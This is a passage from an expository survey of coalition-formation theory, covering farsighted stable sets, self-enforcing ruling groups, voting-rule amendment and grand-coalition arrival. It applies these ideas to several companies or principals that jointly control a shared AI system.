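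For sets with several payoffs, Vohra and Ray use a stricter standard. *Absolute maximality* requires that no coalition at all can gain by stepping in and changing the course of events, even one that has nothing to do with the expected move. They state that a farsighted stable set $F$ in a coalitional game meets this standard if it has two properties:

- *Property A.* If player $j$ gets more at $b$ than at $a$, both in $F$, then $F$ also contains a state where $j$ gets no more than at $a$ and everybody else gets at least as much as at $b$.
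- *Property B.* No group that has formed at one state in $F$ gives all its members more than they get at another state in $F$.

Property A makes it possible to punish one defector without hurting anybody else. Suppose the expected path leads to $a$, and a coalition considers interrupting it to reach $b$. The others can respond by steering towards a state where one member of the coalition gets no more than at $a$ and nobody else gets less than at $b$. They have no reason to refuse, and that member has no reason to join the interruption. The farsighted stable sets of the veto game have this property because whatever one partner loses can go to the other.

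Vohra and Ray say that many farsighted stable sets have both properties, but not all do. *Supplement to “Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set”* (Ray and Vohra, 2019) describes a four-player voting game where Property A fails. Player 4 can win with any one of the others, and players 1, 2 and 3 can win together without it. The winners divide a total payoff of 1. In the farsighted stable set, either players 1, 2 and 3 get a third each, or player 4 gets two thirds and one partner gets a third.

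Suppose that all four players are in the winning group with shares (0, 0, 0.36, 0.64). Player 4 is expected to take over with either player 1 or player 2, which would leave player 3 with nothing. Player 3 can prevent this by leaving first. If the remaining players divide its 0.36 equally, the shares become (0.12, 0.12, 0, 0.76). Player 4 now has more than two thirds and no longer wants a takeover. Players 1 and 2 do, and they need player 3, so those three end up with a third each. By leaving, player 3 gets almost as much as it had before. A principal who expected to lose its place in a shared AI could try the same thing if it could come back after leaving. This wouldn't work in the exclusion example, because nobody who has lost control ever regains it.

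The proof of Vohra and Ray's theorem needs repair because it uses a lemma that Newton's counterexample, mentioned in the previous section, shows to be false as stated. The lemma is about rewriting chains of indirect dominance so that the coalitions that move early simply break up into single players, nobody moves twice before the last step, and everyone who has moved takes part in that step. The rewriting assumes that players who haven't moved yet get the same as they did in the original chain.

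Under Newton's added condition, the fate of those left behind depends only on their own group, not on what outsiders were doing before the breakup, what outsiders do afterwards, or which outsiders took part. The *Corrigendum to “Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set”* (Newton, 2021) describes the repaired conditions as consistent with coalitional sovereignty. These conditions might not hold for a shared AI, because what the remaining partners can achieve after a departure could depend a good deal on whether the departing principal joins a rival project.

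Kimya (2022), in *Coalition Formation Under Dominance Invariance*, looks instead for games in which hope and fear lead to the same answer. Two conditions are enough:

- *Dominance invariance*: one state indirectly dominates another only if it also does so directly.
- *No infinite chains*: there is no endless sequence of states in which each directly dominates the one before.

Under these conditions there is exactly one farsighted stable set, and it is also the largest consistent set. Whenever the ordinary or strong rational expectations set exists, it is the same set.

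The exclusion example meets both conditions. No chain achieves anything that a single move couldn't, and the moves soon run out because each one removes a principal. The principals have nothing to disagree about when predicting the next move, because once A and B have excluded C, the only possible move is for B to exclude A, and B gains by it. The withdrawal example fails dominance invariance because $z$ dominates $x$ only through the suspension. In the roommate problem, dominance invariance holds but the chain of new pairs never ends. As a result, the largest consistent set contains all three pairings, while no farsighted stable set exists.

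Kimya warns that the conditions are very strong in some settings. With transferable utility, only trivial games satisfy dominance invariance. The conditions aren't necessary, though. When principal 1 can rent out its computers, $z$ still dominates $x$ only indirectly, but the farsighted stable set and the largest consistent set are both $\{z\}$.

### Expectations with a memory

A rational expectation in Dutta and Vohra's sense can't depend on how the principals reached the current state. This rules out a natural convention for the suspension, in which talks always restore the terms in force before it, so that a suspension from $x$ ends at $x$ and a suspension from $z$ ends at $z$. The principals are at $y$ in both cases, so they can follow this convention only if they remember which state they came from. If they do follow it, all ten bargains in the longer version of the example are stable,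 because nobody can gain by suspending supply.

Ray and Vohra call the farsighted stable set "fundamentally a history-dependent object". In the veto game, the return after a collapse has to favour whichever partner had more before it, and the principals can arrange this if they remember the previous division. The return then follows a rule based on the past, although it looks inconsistent in Dutta and Vohra's framework.

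Memory can also produce stability where there was none. Vartiainen (2010) shows this in *Dynamic coalitional equilibrium*, using a version of the roommate problem. In the numbers used earlier, principals 1 and 2 get (3, 2, 0) as partners, 2 and 3 get (0, 3, 2), and 1 and 3 get (2, 0, 3). Suppose everyone expects that when a settled pair breaks up, partners will change once more and the resulting pair will last. If principals 1 and 2 are settled, principal 2 is tempted to join principal 3. But principal 3 would then leave for principal 1, and principal 2 would end with nothing instead of 2, so it stays with principal 1.

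The punishment is credible because principals 1 and 3 both gain by carrying it out. The same kind of punishment protects each of the other two pairs. A partnership between principals 2 and 3 will last if they started with it, but not if they formed it by breaking up the pair of 1 and 2. Three companies that insist on control and won't accept money for it could therefore reach a stable arrangement, as long as they keep track of who left whom.

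In *Coalition Formation and History Dependence*, Dutta and Vartiainen (2017) add memory to the rational expectations solution and prove that it then exists in every game with finitely many states. They also prove that the strong version exists in games with transferable utility where separate coalitions never lose by merging, even if what one coalition can earn depends on how the others are organised. The second result therefore allows for side effects such as competition from a rival AI.

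The drawback is that memory supports far more arrangements. One such solution for games with transferable utility contains every efficient division that gives something to each player who adds value to the rest. In the game where three principals divide 12 and any two can secure 6, it includes both (4, 4, 4) and (1, 1, 10). The two theories of what a departing group may impose disagreed about every division of that game, but with memory the choice between them hardly matters.

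Vartiainen studies processes in which coalitions make their best moves after every possible history and negotiations always end. He proves that the final states still lie inside the largest consistent set, which gives Chwe's test a firmer basis than caution alone. If principal 1 can rent out its computers, $x$ is outside the set, so no such process can keep the old weights in place, whatever rewards and punishments it uses. With the original payoffs, $x$ is inside the set, and the convention of restoring the previous terms is enough to support $x$. Vartiainen also gives an example in which every such process leads to an inefficient outcome, even though the players can negotiate for as long as they like.

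### Principals who expect different things

All these solutions assume that the principals share one expectation. Bloch and van den Nouweland (2019), in *Farsighted Stability With Heterogeneous Expectations*, let each player have its own. They keep maximality and count a state as stable if it is the only stationary state in some player's expectation. In the matching and voting models they study, letting expectations differ greatly expands the set of stable states.

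Nisan's *What is a VNM stable set, really?* (2021) reaches a similar result from the older theory, which uses direct dominance. Nisan interprets a vNM stable set as the set of outcomes that everybody considers plausible. Internal stability then means that no plausible outcome dominates another, and external stability means that people rule out an outcome only if a plausible one dominates it. Lucas's ten-player game has no such set because three of the players can pass a loss among themselves like a "hot potato", while two others gain each time it changes hands.

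Nisan suggests that the player holding the loss might keep it because of its beliefs about what the others believe. It may think that passing the loss on won't work, because the next player would pass it on again, believing that the one after that would keep it. Nisan therefore gives each player its own list of plausible outcomes, along with beliefs about what the others would think if a given outcome were on the table. A proof sketch shows that suitable beliefs exist in every zero-sum game. Nisan admits that there are far too many of them, because in some games a player can regard any single outcome as the only plausible one. Players can hold on to almost any belief if they may also believe that the others are badly mistaken.

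In the withdrawal example, different expectations could produce an outcome that no shared expectation allows. Suppose principal 1 is sure that the talks will end at $z$, while principals 2 and 3 are sure of $x$. Principal 1 suspends supply, and each side waits for the other to give in. While they wait, principal 1 gets 1 a year instead of 2, and the others get 2 instead of 4. Every solution in this section that uses a common expectation rules out this deadlock by assumption, because $y$ can't be stationary when all three would gain by leaving it.

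The opposite mistake is harder to notice. If principal 1 is wrongly sure that the others would hold out for $x$, when they would have conceded $z$, it never suspends supply. The old weights then stay in place, and nothing reveals the mistake to principal 1.

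## When does the fear of being excluded next hold a group together?

Such mistakes are unlikely in the exclusion example, because everyone can see who would be excluded next. For this reason, joint control by principals with powers 3, 4 and 5 passed every test except the core, but other groups may be less safe.

*Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) presents a general model of this situation. A revised version appeared in a journal in 2008 as *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*. The model describes juntas and ruling parties, whose members have no court to enforce their promises to each other. Any part of the ruling group with enough power can remove the rest, and some of the survivors can then do the same. The model does not cover AI, so applying it to a shared AI requires the same assumptions as the exclusion example.

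### Self-enforcing groups

Let $\gamma_i$ be the power of principal $i$, and let $\alpha$ be the share of power needed to exclude somebody, which is at least a half. A subgroup $Y$ of the ruling group $X$ is *winning* in $X$ if

$$\sum_{i \in Y} \gamma_i > \alpha \sum_{i \in X} \gamma_i.$$

A group is *self-enforcing* if no smaller subgroup is both winning in it and self-enforcing. Each group's status depends only on smaller groups, so the definition isn't circular, and one can work out which groups are self-enforcing by starting with single principals and moving up to larger groups.

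A single principal is always self-enforcing. Under majority rule ($\alpha = 1/2$), a pair is not self-enforcing, because the stronger member has more than half of the pair's power and can exclude the other. Pairs therefore don't threaten a group of three, which is self-enforcing as long as no member has more power than the other two combined. For example, a group with powers 3, 4 and 5 is self-enforcing, since 5 is less than 3 + 4.

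In this kind of game, the self-enforcing groups are exactly the members of the vNM stable set, and this set stays the same when players look further ahead. Suppose a chain of exclusions leads from $X$ to a smaller group $Z$. Everyone who makes the first move must expect to gain, so they all belong to $Z$. They had enough power to win in $X$, so $Z$ did too, and it could have excluded the others in one step. So any group that indirectly dominates $X$ also dominates it directly, and by Kimya's theorem the farsighted stable set and the largest consistent set are the same as the vNM stable set.

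Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2012), in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs*, found that the same principle holds in a much wider class of political games. An arrangement lasts because the alternatives that powerful groups would prefer are unstable.

### Who loses a place

Suppose a fourth principal, D, with power 10, controls the AI together with A, B and C. The total is now 22, so D has no majority. But D outweighs any two of the others, so it could take over any smaller group that included it, and none of them can safely join it in one. A, B and C have 12 of the 22 and are safe with one another, so they exclude D, the strongest of the four.

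Great strength doesn't always have this effect. If the powers are 2, 4, 7 and 10, the strongest principal keeps its place and the weakest loses it. The total is 23, and any three of the four have more than half, but only one group of three is safe for its members:

| Group that remains | Total power | Strongest member's share | Self-enforcing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 7, 10 | 21 | 48% | yes |
| 2, 7, 10 | 19 | 53% | no |
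| 2, 4, 10 | 16 | 63% | no |
| 2, 4, 7 | 13 | 54% | no |

The principals with powers 4 and 7 can work with the strongest because their combined power just exceeds its power. The others don't need the weakest principal for protection, and each gets a larger share without it.

Sometimes more than one group is self-enforcing. If four principals have powers 3, 4, 5 and 6, for example, any three of them form a self-enforcing group. The model then predicts that the group with the least total power will form, which in this case is the one with powers 3, 4 and 5. Each of its members gets a larger share there than in any other self-enforcing group, and together they have enough votes to form it.

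A principal can gain by becoming weaker. In the group with powers 3, 4, 5 and 10, suppose D scraps enough of its computers to reduce its power to 4.5. The leanest safe group is now 3, 4 and 4.5, which leaves out C. D ends up with 39% of the influence instead of nothing. This works only if D can't get its power back. Selling a data centre might reassure the others, but switching it off probably wouldn't.

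### Stable sizes and cascades

When principals have nearly equal powers, the stability of a group depends largely on its size. Under majority rule the stable sizes are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. If $s$ is a stable size, the next one is $2s + 1$. In any larger group of up to $2s$ members, some $s$ of them have more than half of the power and can safely exclude the rest. In a group of $2s + 1$, any $s$ members have less than half of the power, so a winning subgroup would need between $s + 1$ and $2s$ members, and all groups of those sizes are unstable.

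A small difference in the rules can change this sequence. If the principals have *exactly* equal powers, as under a charter that gives each one vote, a pair is stable because neither member has more than half. Two of three principals can then exclude the third without fearing each other, and the stable sizes become 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. By this reasoning, three companies with one vote each would be less safe than three whose votes differed slightly. I wouldn't expect real companies to follow the arithmetic so closely, but a pair that can only deadlock is a real danger to a third party.

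When a group loses one member, several others can lose their places too. If one of seven nearly equal principals goes bankrupt, the remaining six aren't a stable group, so three of them exclude the other three. If a group of three loses a member, the stronger of the remaining two takes everything. The members of a stable group therefore have a reason to keep a failing partner, even one that no longer contributes anything useful.

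The model doesn't allow newcomers, but if it did, even a small one could displace an existing member. Suppose A, B and C, with powers 3, 4 and 5, consider admitting a principal with power 2. A, B and the newcomer would then have 9 of the 14 and form the leanest safe group, so C would lose its place. If C could block the admission, it should, even if the newcomer's data would make the AI more valuable to everybody. This is an instance of another general result in the 2012 paper, that people may resist an efficient change because of the further changes it would lead to.

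### Why a higher majority may protect fewer members

Requiring more than two thirds of the power for an exclusion can get a weak principal excluded, even if the rule is meant to protect such principals. In the exclusion example, B refuses to help C exclude A under majority rule because C would then hold 5 of the remaining 9 units of power and could exclude B. Under the two-thirds rule, B and C can still exclude A with their 9 of the 12 units, but C's 56% of the remaining power is too little to exclude B. B is therefore willing to join C, and A is excluded.

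ABC is safe if the requirement is below 5/9, because every pair would then collapse. It is unsafe from 5/9 up to 3/4, because at least one pair, B and C, can exclude A and then remain stable. From 3/4 upwards it is safe again, because no pair has enough power to exclude anyone. Raising the requirement from below 5/9 into the unsafe range is therefore worse for A than leaving it alone.

In *Political Economy of Redistribution*, Diermeier, Egorov and Sonin (2017) reached a similar conclusion about wealth in a model of repeated bargaining. Giving more players a veto, or requiring a larger majority for redistribution, may make property less secure. In an earlier version with the same title, Sonin and Egorov (2016) explain that players without a veto protect each other because they expect to suffer later if somebody like them loses out now. In a stable allocation, these players form classes whose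 members have equal wealth.

A veto can break up such a class. For example, suppose three principals divide the revenue from an AI. Two votes are enough to change the division, but principal 1 has a veto. Principals 2 and 3 have equal shares. If 1 and 2 took everything from 3, 3 would have nothing left to lose and, for a small reward, would help 1 take 2's share. Principal 2 can foresee this, so it sides with 3. If principal 2 also has a veto, it no longer needs 3's protection and can join 1 in taking 3's share.

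### Patience, and what happens to the votes of the excluded

These results assume that the principals care mainly about where the exclusions end. If they care only about the next move, every group of two or more ends with a single ruler under majority rule. The others can always gain immediately by excluding the weakest member, and they can repeat this until two are left, when the stronger excludes the weaker.

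The exclusion example shows how patient the principals have to be. Suppose each exclusion takes one period, and let $\delta$ again be the discount factor. If A helps B to exclude C, it gets 3/7 for one period and nothing afterwards, compared with 1/4 in every period if it refuses. It gains only if

$$(1-\delta)\,\tfrac{3}{7} > \tfrac{1}{4},$$

that is, if $\delta$ is below 5/12. The other two plots need even more impatience: A joins C only if $\delta$ is below 1/3, and B joins C only if it is below 1/4. So joint control lasts if $\delta$ is at least 5/12, while very impatient principals end up with one of them in sole control.

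Fear of being excluded next also depends on excluded members losing their votes. Suppose that C loses all influence over the AI's objectives but can still vote on who controls it. After A and B exclude C, another exclusion still needs more than 6 of the original 12, and B has only 4. A is therefore safe with B, so they can exclude C at once. Neither would gain by switching to C, because C's greater power would leave them a smaller share. A and B thus form the *minimum winning coalition*, the group with just enough power to win.

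| Powers | Who rules if the excluded lose their votes | Who rules if they keep them |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4 |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 2, 4, 7, 10 | 4, 7, 10 | 2, 10 |
| Seven nearly equal | all seven | four of them |

In the third row, the weakest principal goes from unneeded to ideal partner, because with its help the strongest can just cross the threshold while giving up the least.

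In the exclusion example, letting excluded principals keep their votes removes the threat that held the three together, even though such a charter might look more protective. A binding pact between A and B would have the same effect, and a shared AI might be able to enforce one. However, the right-hand column assumes that power fixes everyone's share. If C could offer B a larger share than its power justified, B might leave A after all, and majorities would again change endlessly.

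### How much does history support the model?

The 2008 version illustrates the model with the Soviet Politburo. Suppose its five members have powers 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20, where 20 is Stalin and 10 is Lavrenty Beria, who had run the secret police. All five are safe together. The four weaker members have 22 of the 42 units of power, enough to remove Stalin, but the three weakest would then exclude Beria. Stalin could remove any of the others with some help, but he would then have more power than all his remaining helpers combined and could exclude them too.

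If one of the four weaker members dies, the strongest can exclude everybody else. If the strongest dies, the three weakest exclude the member with power 10. After Stalin died in March 1953, Beria looked like the most powerful man in the country, but his colleagues had him arrested in June and he was dead by the end of the year.

The example illustrates the model well but doesn't test it. Nobody measured the members' powers before the event, and the prediction depends heavily on the numbers chosen. If the four survivors had had powers 2, 4, 7 and 10, the model would have predicted the removal of the weakest. Beria's colleagues also had reasons to fear a man with his record, regardless of what they expected to happen to one another afterwards. According to the model, the members who removed him should then have been safe from one another, yet by 1957 Khrushchev had forced Malenkov and Molotov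 out of the leadership. Their relative powers had probably changed by then, but one could explain any failed prediction that way.

The 2006 paper makes a prediction that can be tested without measuring power. Under majority rule, pairs are almost never self-enforcing but groups of three can be, so three-person juntas should be more common than two-person ones. If they are, the reason may simply be that many countries have an army, a navy and an air force, and each commander wants a seat.

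Egorov and Sonin's (2026) survey, *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, cites an estimate that coups removed 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002. Insiders are clearly dangerous to one another. The survey also cites work arguing that "winner-take-all" is a misleading description of many such regimes, where factions that can't defeat each other remain in balance. Both findings fit the model, but neither shows that fear of being excluded next maintains the balance. Egorov and Sonin note that threats can shape politics as much when nobody carries them out as when somebody does, but a plot that nobody joins leaves little trace, so the cases that matter most for the theory are the hardest to count.

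### When members vote on the voting rule

So far the voting rule has stayed fixed while the membership shrank. If principals can amend their charter, they could also lose influence through a change to the rule itself. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* studies this danger using a different measure of influence, the chance that a yes-or-no decision goes a voter's way. Its main application is to organisations that hold assets on a blockchain and govern themselves by voting.

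Suppose each voter is equally likely to support or oppose any future motion, independently of the others. With three voters, majority rule gives each of them a 75% chance of getting its way. Unanimity gives each 62.5%, because a voter who opposes a motion always succeeds but one who supports it succeeds only a quarter of the time. All three would therefore vote to replace unanimity with majority rule.

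Under majority rule, each of five voters has a 68.75% chance of winning a vote. Any three of them have the majority needed to take the vote away from the other two, which would raise their own chances to 75%. The process then stops, even if the voters are myopic, because two of the three would gain nothing by removing the third. The third's vote matters only when the other two disagree, and then one of them has to lose anyway. In the exclusion example, however, removing the third principal immediately gives the other two larger shares. Whether three principals need foresight to stay together therefore depends on whether influence over an AI is more like a share of something or more like a chance of winning votes.

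The paper finds that dictatorship is the only rule that maintains itself under the following conditions:

- Voters are equally likely to support or oppose each motion, as above.
- Voters who are indifferent between the old rule and a new one may vote for the change.
- The alternatives include every rule under which extra support never defeats a motion, unanimous support always passes it, and unanimous opposition always blocks it.

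Majority rule among three voters fails this test. Suppose a new rule passes a motion whenever voter 1 or voter 2 supports it. Voter 1 now wins when it alone is in favour but loses when voter 2 alone is in favour, so its chance of getting its way remains 75%. The same is true of voter 2, while voter 3's chance drops to 50%. Voters 1 and 2 have no reason to want or oppose the new rule, but their two votes would be enough to adopt it.

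The paper defends this treatment of indifference as suitable for the long run, since any way of breaking a tie may eventually occur. But the result seems too weak to show that joint control must end in dictatorship. If indifferent voters stick with the existing rule, two other kinds of rule also survive, whatever beliefs the voters share about future motions. One is majority rule among three voters. The other gives one voter a veto, but that voter needs the support of someone from a fixed list to pass a motion. In both, as in a dictatorship, one or two voters are always enough to pass a motion. Two voters who win whenever they agree can't both gain from a new rule, so they never agree to replace the old one.

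More rules survive when voters look ahead. The paper's farsighted test is less demanding than the ones in earlier sections, because only the coalition that starts a chain has to consider where it ends, while later movers need only gain from their own move. With four voters and weighted votes, 30 of the 80 possible rules survive if voters are myopic and keep the existing rule when indifferent, and ten more survive if voters look ahead. With five voters, foresight raises the number of surviving rules from 80 to 166, out of 1,683.

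One of the ten extra rules gives voters 1 and 2 one vote each and voters 3 and 4 two votes each, with four of the six needed to pass a motion. Voters 1, 2 and 3 have enough votes to replace it, and there is a rule that would suit all three of them better:

| Rule | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes 1, 1, 2, 2; four needed | 62.5% | 62.5% | 75% | 75% |
| Votes 2, 2, 3, 1; five needed | 68.75% | 68.75% | 81.25% | 56.25% |
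| Majority of voters 1, 2 and 4 | 75% | 75% | 50% | 75% |

But under the new rule, voters 1, 2 and 4 would have the five votes they need to move to the last rule, where voter 3 has no vote. Voter 3 should therefore refuse to help with the first change, for much the same reason that A refuses to help B exclude C. This refusal protects a rule that also treats its least favoured voters better than any of the 30 rules that survive without foresight, each of which leaves somebody with a chance below 62.5%.

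Members may also hold together because they make better decisions as a group. In an extension of the model, a ruling committee divides a fixed benefit among its members and also makes decisions that affect everyone. Each member judges correctly with some probability above a half. If only the fixed benefit matters, committees shrink to one or two members. If decisions matter as well, much larger committees can last. For example, when the fixed benefit has 60% of the weight and members are right 60% of the time, a committee of 217 is stable, although so are a dictatorship and a small oligarchy. The stable committee gets smaller as its members become better judges, because fewer of them are needed to reach a good decision. The paper notes that AI could have this effect by improving each voter's judgement.

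A charter can also set a separate rule for its own amendment. The paper proves that if amendments need unanimity, an odd number of voters will never replace simple majority rule, whatever beliefs they share. Any other rule would reverse some majority decisions, and each reversal hurts more voters than it helps, so they can't all gain from the change. But requiring unanimity for amendments doesn't protect every rule. If ordinary decisions also need unanimity and the voters expect most motions to have two supporters out of three, they will all agree to switch to majority rule.

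This protection works only if the principals respect the amendment rule. The paper warns that a majority in charge of budgets, appointments and emergencies could make the rule meaningless in practice. The American states had agreed that any change to the Articles of Confederation would need the consent of all thirteen, but the Constitution that replaced the Articles took effect once nine had ratified it.

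## Does foresight bring the principals together in the first place?

The American states already had a joint arrangement to replace. Principals who each run their own AI would first have to reach one, and a test of stability doesn't show that they will. *Does the grand coalition form?* (Heitzig, 2026) distinguishes persistence, which is whether the *grand coalition* (the one that contains everybody) lasts once it has formed, from arrival, which is whether it forms at all.

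The static theories in the earlier sections deal with whether an arrangement lasts. They show at most that some chain of moves could lead to a stable one. Ronald Coase gave a well-known reason to expect the principals to cooperate anyway. As *Binding Agreements II* (Ray 2006) explains, he argued that negotiations always end in an efficient outcome, and that bargaining power affects only how the parties divide the gains. If so, principals who could produce most by sharing one AI would end up sharing it.

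### Agreements that last one period

Konishi and Ray (2003), in *Coalition formation as a dynamic process*, replace the chain of moves with a process that runs in real time. An agreement binds for one period, after which any coalition with the power to change the state may do so. Everybody collects a payoff in every period, including the ones along the way. If $p(x,y)$ is the probability that state $x$ gives way to state $y$, then $x$ is worth

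$$v_i(x) = u_i(x) + \delta \sum_y p(x,y)\, v_i(y)$$

to principal $i$, where $u_i(x)$ is its payoff this period and $\delta$ is the discount factor.

The process is an equilibrium if it meets two conditions. A coalition moves only if no member would rather stay put for the period and no other move would be better for all of them. And the state always changes if some coalition could strictly gain by changing it. The same probabilities describe what the principals expect and what they do, so their beliefs are correct, which leaves no room for unfounded hope or fear. Cycles cause no difficulty either, since one can simply add up the discounted payoffs. Konishi and Ray prove that an equilibrium exists whenever the number of states is finite, but it may involve chance or never come to rest. (If moves can depend on history, Vartiainen showed that there is always an equilibrium that does come to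 rest and leaves nothing to chance.)

When the principals are patient, this process is connected to the core, even though whether a state is in the core depends only on single moves. If what a coalition can secure doesn't depend on outsiders, and the process involves no chance and ends in the same state wherever it starts, that end state must be in the core when $\delta$ is close enough to 1. Conversely, a core state can be the end of such a process if no coalition could make one of its members better off without hurting the others.

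The reasons differ from those behind the core, though. Suppose three principals get 2 each if they share an AI. Principals 1 and 2 could run it without 3 and get 3 each, while 2 and 3 could run it without 1 and get 4 and 1 respectively. Anyone left out gets nothing, and no other group can produce anything. The core contains only the partnership of 2 and 3. It excludes three-way control because 1 and 2 could both gain by dropping 3, but a farsighted principal 1 would refuse to do this, since 2 would then leave it for 3. Three-way control still fails, because principal 2 will leave alone if $\delta$ is above 1/2, accepting nothing for one period to get 4 in every later period. Patience therefore lowers the total the principals produce from 6 to 5. Coase's argument fails here because the principals can't pay one another.

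A process with more than one end state can settle outside the core. In an example with four players, Konishi and Ray give payoffs of (4, 3, 2, 2) if all four stay together and (2, 2, 4, 3) if they split into two particular pairs. Players 1 and 2 prefer that all four stay together, while 3 and 4 prefer the split. Neither side can move the group to the arrangement it prefers without the other's help, so the players stay at whichever arrangement they reach first. If the process involves no chance or cycles and the players are patient, every end state still belongs to Chwe's largest consistent set.

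Patience guarantees an efficient outcome if all the players have identical payoffs. If their interests differ and chance decides some of the moves, even two players in a simple coordination game can settle on the worse of two outcomes.

### The order of signing

Heitzig studies arrival directly, in a model that builds on earlier work with Kornek. His main illustration is countries linking their carbon markets, and he also discusses software agents. The model has four rules:

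- Agreements can be nested, so a group that already has an agreement can sign a larger one with others.
- Everyone covered by a new agreement must approve it.
- Ending an agreement also ends every agreement that contains it, because one of the signatories no longer exists. In one version of the model this takes the consent of everyone in the outermost agreement affected. In the other, any single member of an agreement can end it.
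- The signatories divide the surplus, meaning what they jointly gain compared with the state without that agreement. Each gets a positive share.

Heitzig also assumes that the grand coalition produces more in total than any other arrangement. So from any state, a single agreement covering everybody would immediately raise everyone's payoff. They may still refuse to sign it, because each one's share depends on which agreements came first. The table shows his example of three identical countries that benefit from one another's efforts and share each surplus equally.

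| Agreements in force | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| A and B | 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 10.5 |
| All three, signed at once | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| A and B first, then all three | 4 | 4 | 5.5 | 13.5 |

If C waits until A and B have signed, it already has 4.5 when it joins and then gets a third of the remaining surplus of 3. Holding out raises its final payoff from 4.5 to 5.5 and leaves A and B with less.

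A and B can hold out as well. Instead of letting C join on these terms, they could cancel their pact and propose that all three sign at once. They would get 2.5 for one period and 4.5 afterwards, instead of 4 in every period. If they can count on C to sign, this is worthwhile when

$$2.5(1-\delta) + 4.5\delta > 4,$$

that is, when $\delta$ is above 3/4.

### Why the grand coalition lasts in this model

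Heitzig proves that a grand coalition, once reached, persists at every discount factor. If ending it takes everyone's consent, every member would have to gain from ending it, which is impossible because their total payoff is already as high as it can be.

If one member is enough, the proof shows that anyone who can bring down the whole structure by cancelling a smaller agreement inside it could have cancelled that agreement just before the grand coalition formed, with the same result. A member who preferred that result wouldn't have signed the last agreement. Cancelling only the outermost agreement would restore the previous state, which everybody had just chosen to leave.

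This proof depends heavily on the rule that ending an agreement ends everything built on it. In the three-firm cartel from the first section, a firm can earn 16 by leaving because the other two stay together. Under Heitzig's rule, a firm that ended an agreement that all three had signed at once would earn only 9, because the other two would have no agreement either. He doesn't analyse the case in which one party leaves and the rest carry on, as the other countries did when the United States left the Paris Agreement. His model also doesn't let a majority expel anyone. The result doesn't show that the three principals in the exclusion example are safe from one another.

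### When the parties are sure to get there

In Heitzig's model, the process can come to rest only at a grand coalition. (If one member can end an agreement, this also requires that certain exact ties don't occur.) Arrival can therefore fail in only one way, with the parties making and breaking smaller agreements for ever. Heitzig rules this out in three cases:

- *The parties are impatient.* If $\delta$ is low enough and every agreement benefits its signatories, nobody cancels one for the sake of a later gain. Agreements only accumulate, and $n$ parties reach the grand coalition in at most $n-1$ steps.
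- *There are only three parties.* Any smaller agreement is then a pair, and the only way to replace it with another pair is to cancel it first. Someone who signed it has to take part in cancelling it, and the same party can't gain both by signing and by cancelling.
- *Quarrels over shares are small.* If every party prefers its worst possible grand coalition to its best smaller arrangement, nobody has reason to keep cycling. The proof covers the version in which ending an agreement takes everyone's consent. If one member can end it, a gap remains.

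The three countries in the table don't meet the last condition, because each gets 4 in its worst grand coalition but 4.5 as the outsider to a pair. They still reach full cooperation because there are only three of them.

### A cycle with four parties

Heitzig found payoffs for four parties that seemed to keep them apart for ever. A and B can organise and take a large benefit from C and D, but only while C and D are unorganised. All four together would produce 256 per period.

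| Agreements in force | Payoffs (A, B, C, D) | Payoffs if all four signed now | Next move in the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 112, 128 | 4, 4, 116, 132 | A and B sign |
| A and B | 120, 120, 0, 0 | 124, 124, 4, 4 | C and D sign |
| A and B; C and D | 0, 0, 120, 120 | 4, 4, 124, 124 | A and B cancel |
| C and D | 0, 0, −8, 8 | 64, 64, 56, 72 | C and D cancel |

The cycle produces an average of only 180 per period. In each of the first three states, signing the full agreement would leave two parties with 4 forever, and with $\delta = 1/2$ they do better by continuing the cycle. In the last state, all four would prefer the full agreement to staying where they are, but C and D gain even more by cancelling their own agreement and returning to the start. Each party would like some version of the grand coalition, but at least one party has a reason to block each version when it is available.

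This cycle relies on an earlier and weaker definition of a worthwhile move, which compared a move only with the value of the current state. Under Heitzig's present definition, a move is worthwhile only if everyone who must consent to it does at least as well as they could expect from the negotiations otherwise. Each party can also propose staying in the current state.

These changes rule out any cycle that follows a fixed schedule. A party's prospects must return to their starting level after each full round, so they can't improve at every step. Before a step that doesn't improve them, the party would rather pause. In the model, each party's favourite among the acceptable moves has some chance of happening, so the process will sometimes pause, which breaks the schedule. In the first row, for example, C and D would rather adjourn than let A and B sign.

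Heitzig has neither found nor ruled out a cycle that proceeds at random. He simulated parties who sometimes make mistakes, using payoffs that had supported the old cycle and letting any member end an agreement. The parties spent up to 18% of their time in the cycle at a moderate error rate, but almost none as the errors disappeared. This suggests that mistakes keep the cycle going. The result is only limited reassurance, because real negotiators make mistakes.

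Cycles also seem uncommon in ordinary economic models. Under the earlier definition, Heitzig tried several hundred sets of numbers in each of two models, one of public goods and one of competing firms. Every equilibrium he found settled at a grand coalition. He hasn't yet repeated this search under the new definition.

### Faster negotiation and holding out

Heitzig breaks the discount factor down as

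$$\delta = (1-\beta)\,e^{-\rho\,\Delta t}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the rate at which the parties discount the future, $\Delta t$ is the time between opportunities to change the state, and $\beta$ is the probability per period that the process breaks down permanently. Impatience, slow negotiations and fragile negotiations all lower $\delta$, and they can't be told apart in the model because they affect it only through $\delta$.

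Automated negotiators could make $\Delta t$ very short. Suppose that $\rho$ is 5% a year and the risk of breakdown is 2% a year. With one round of talks a year, $\delta$ is about 0.93, but with one a day it is about 0.9998. These figures assume that the risk depends on how much time passes. If each round instead carries a 2% risk however short it is, $\delta$ can't exceed 0.98, and speeding up the talks mainly adds more chances for them to break down.

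One more period outside the grand coalition costs the parties a total of

$$(1-\delta)\,(V^* - V(x)),$$

where $V^*$ is their total payoff in the grand coalition and $V(x)$ is the total in the current state. As $\delta$ approaches 1, this cost approaches zero, so a party can refuse today's terms cheaply and wait for better ones. Patience might seem likely to help cooperation, but here it makes arrival harder to prove. A few refusals do little harm when each costs a day, but the parties may go on refusing for ever.

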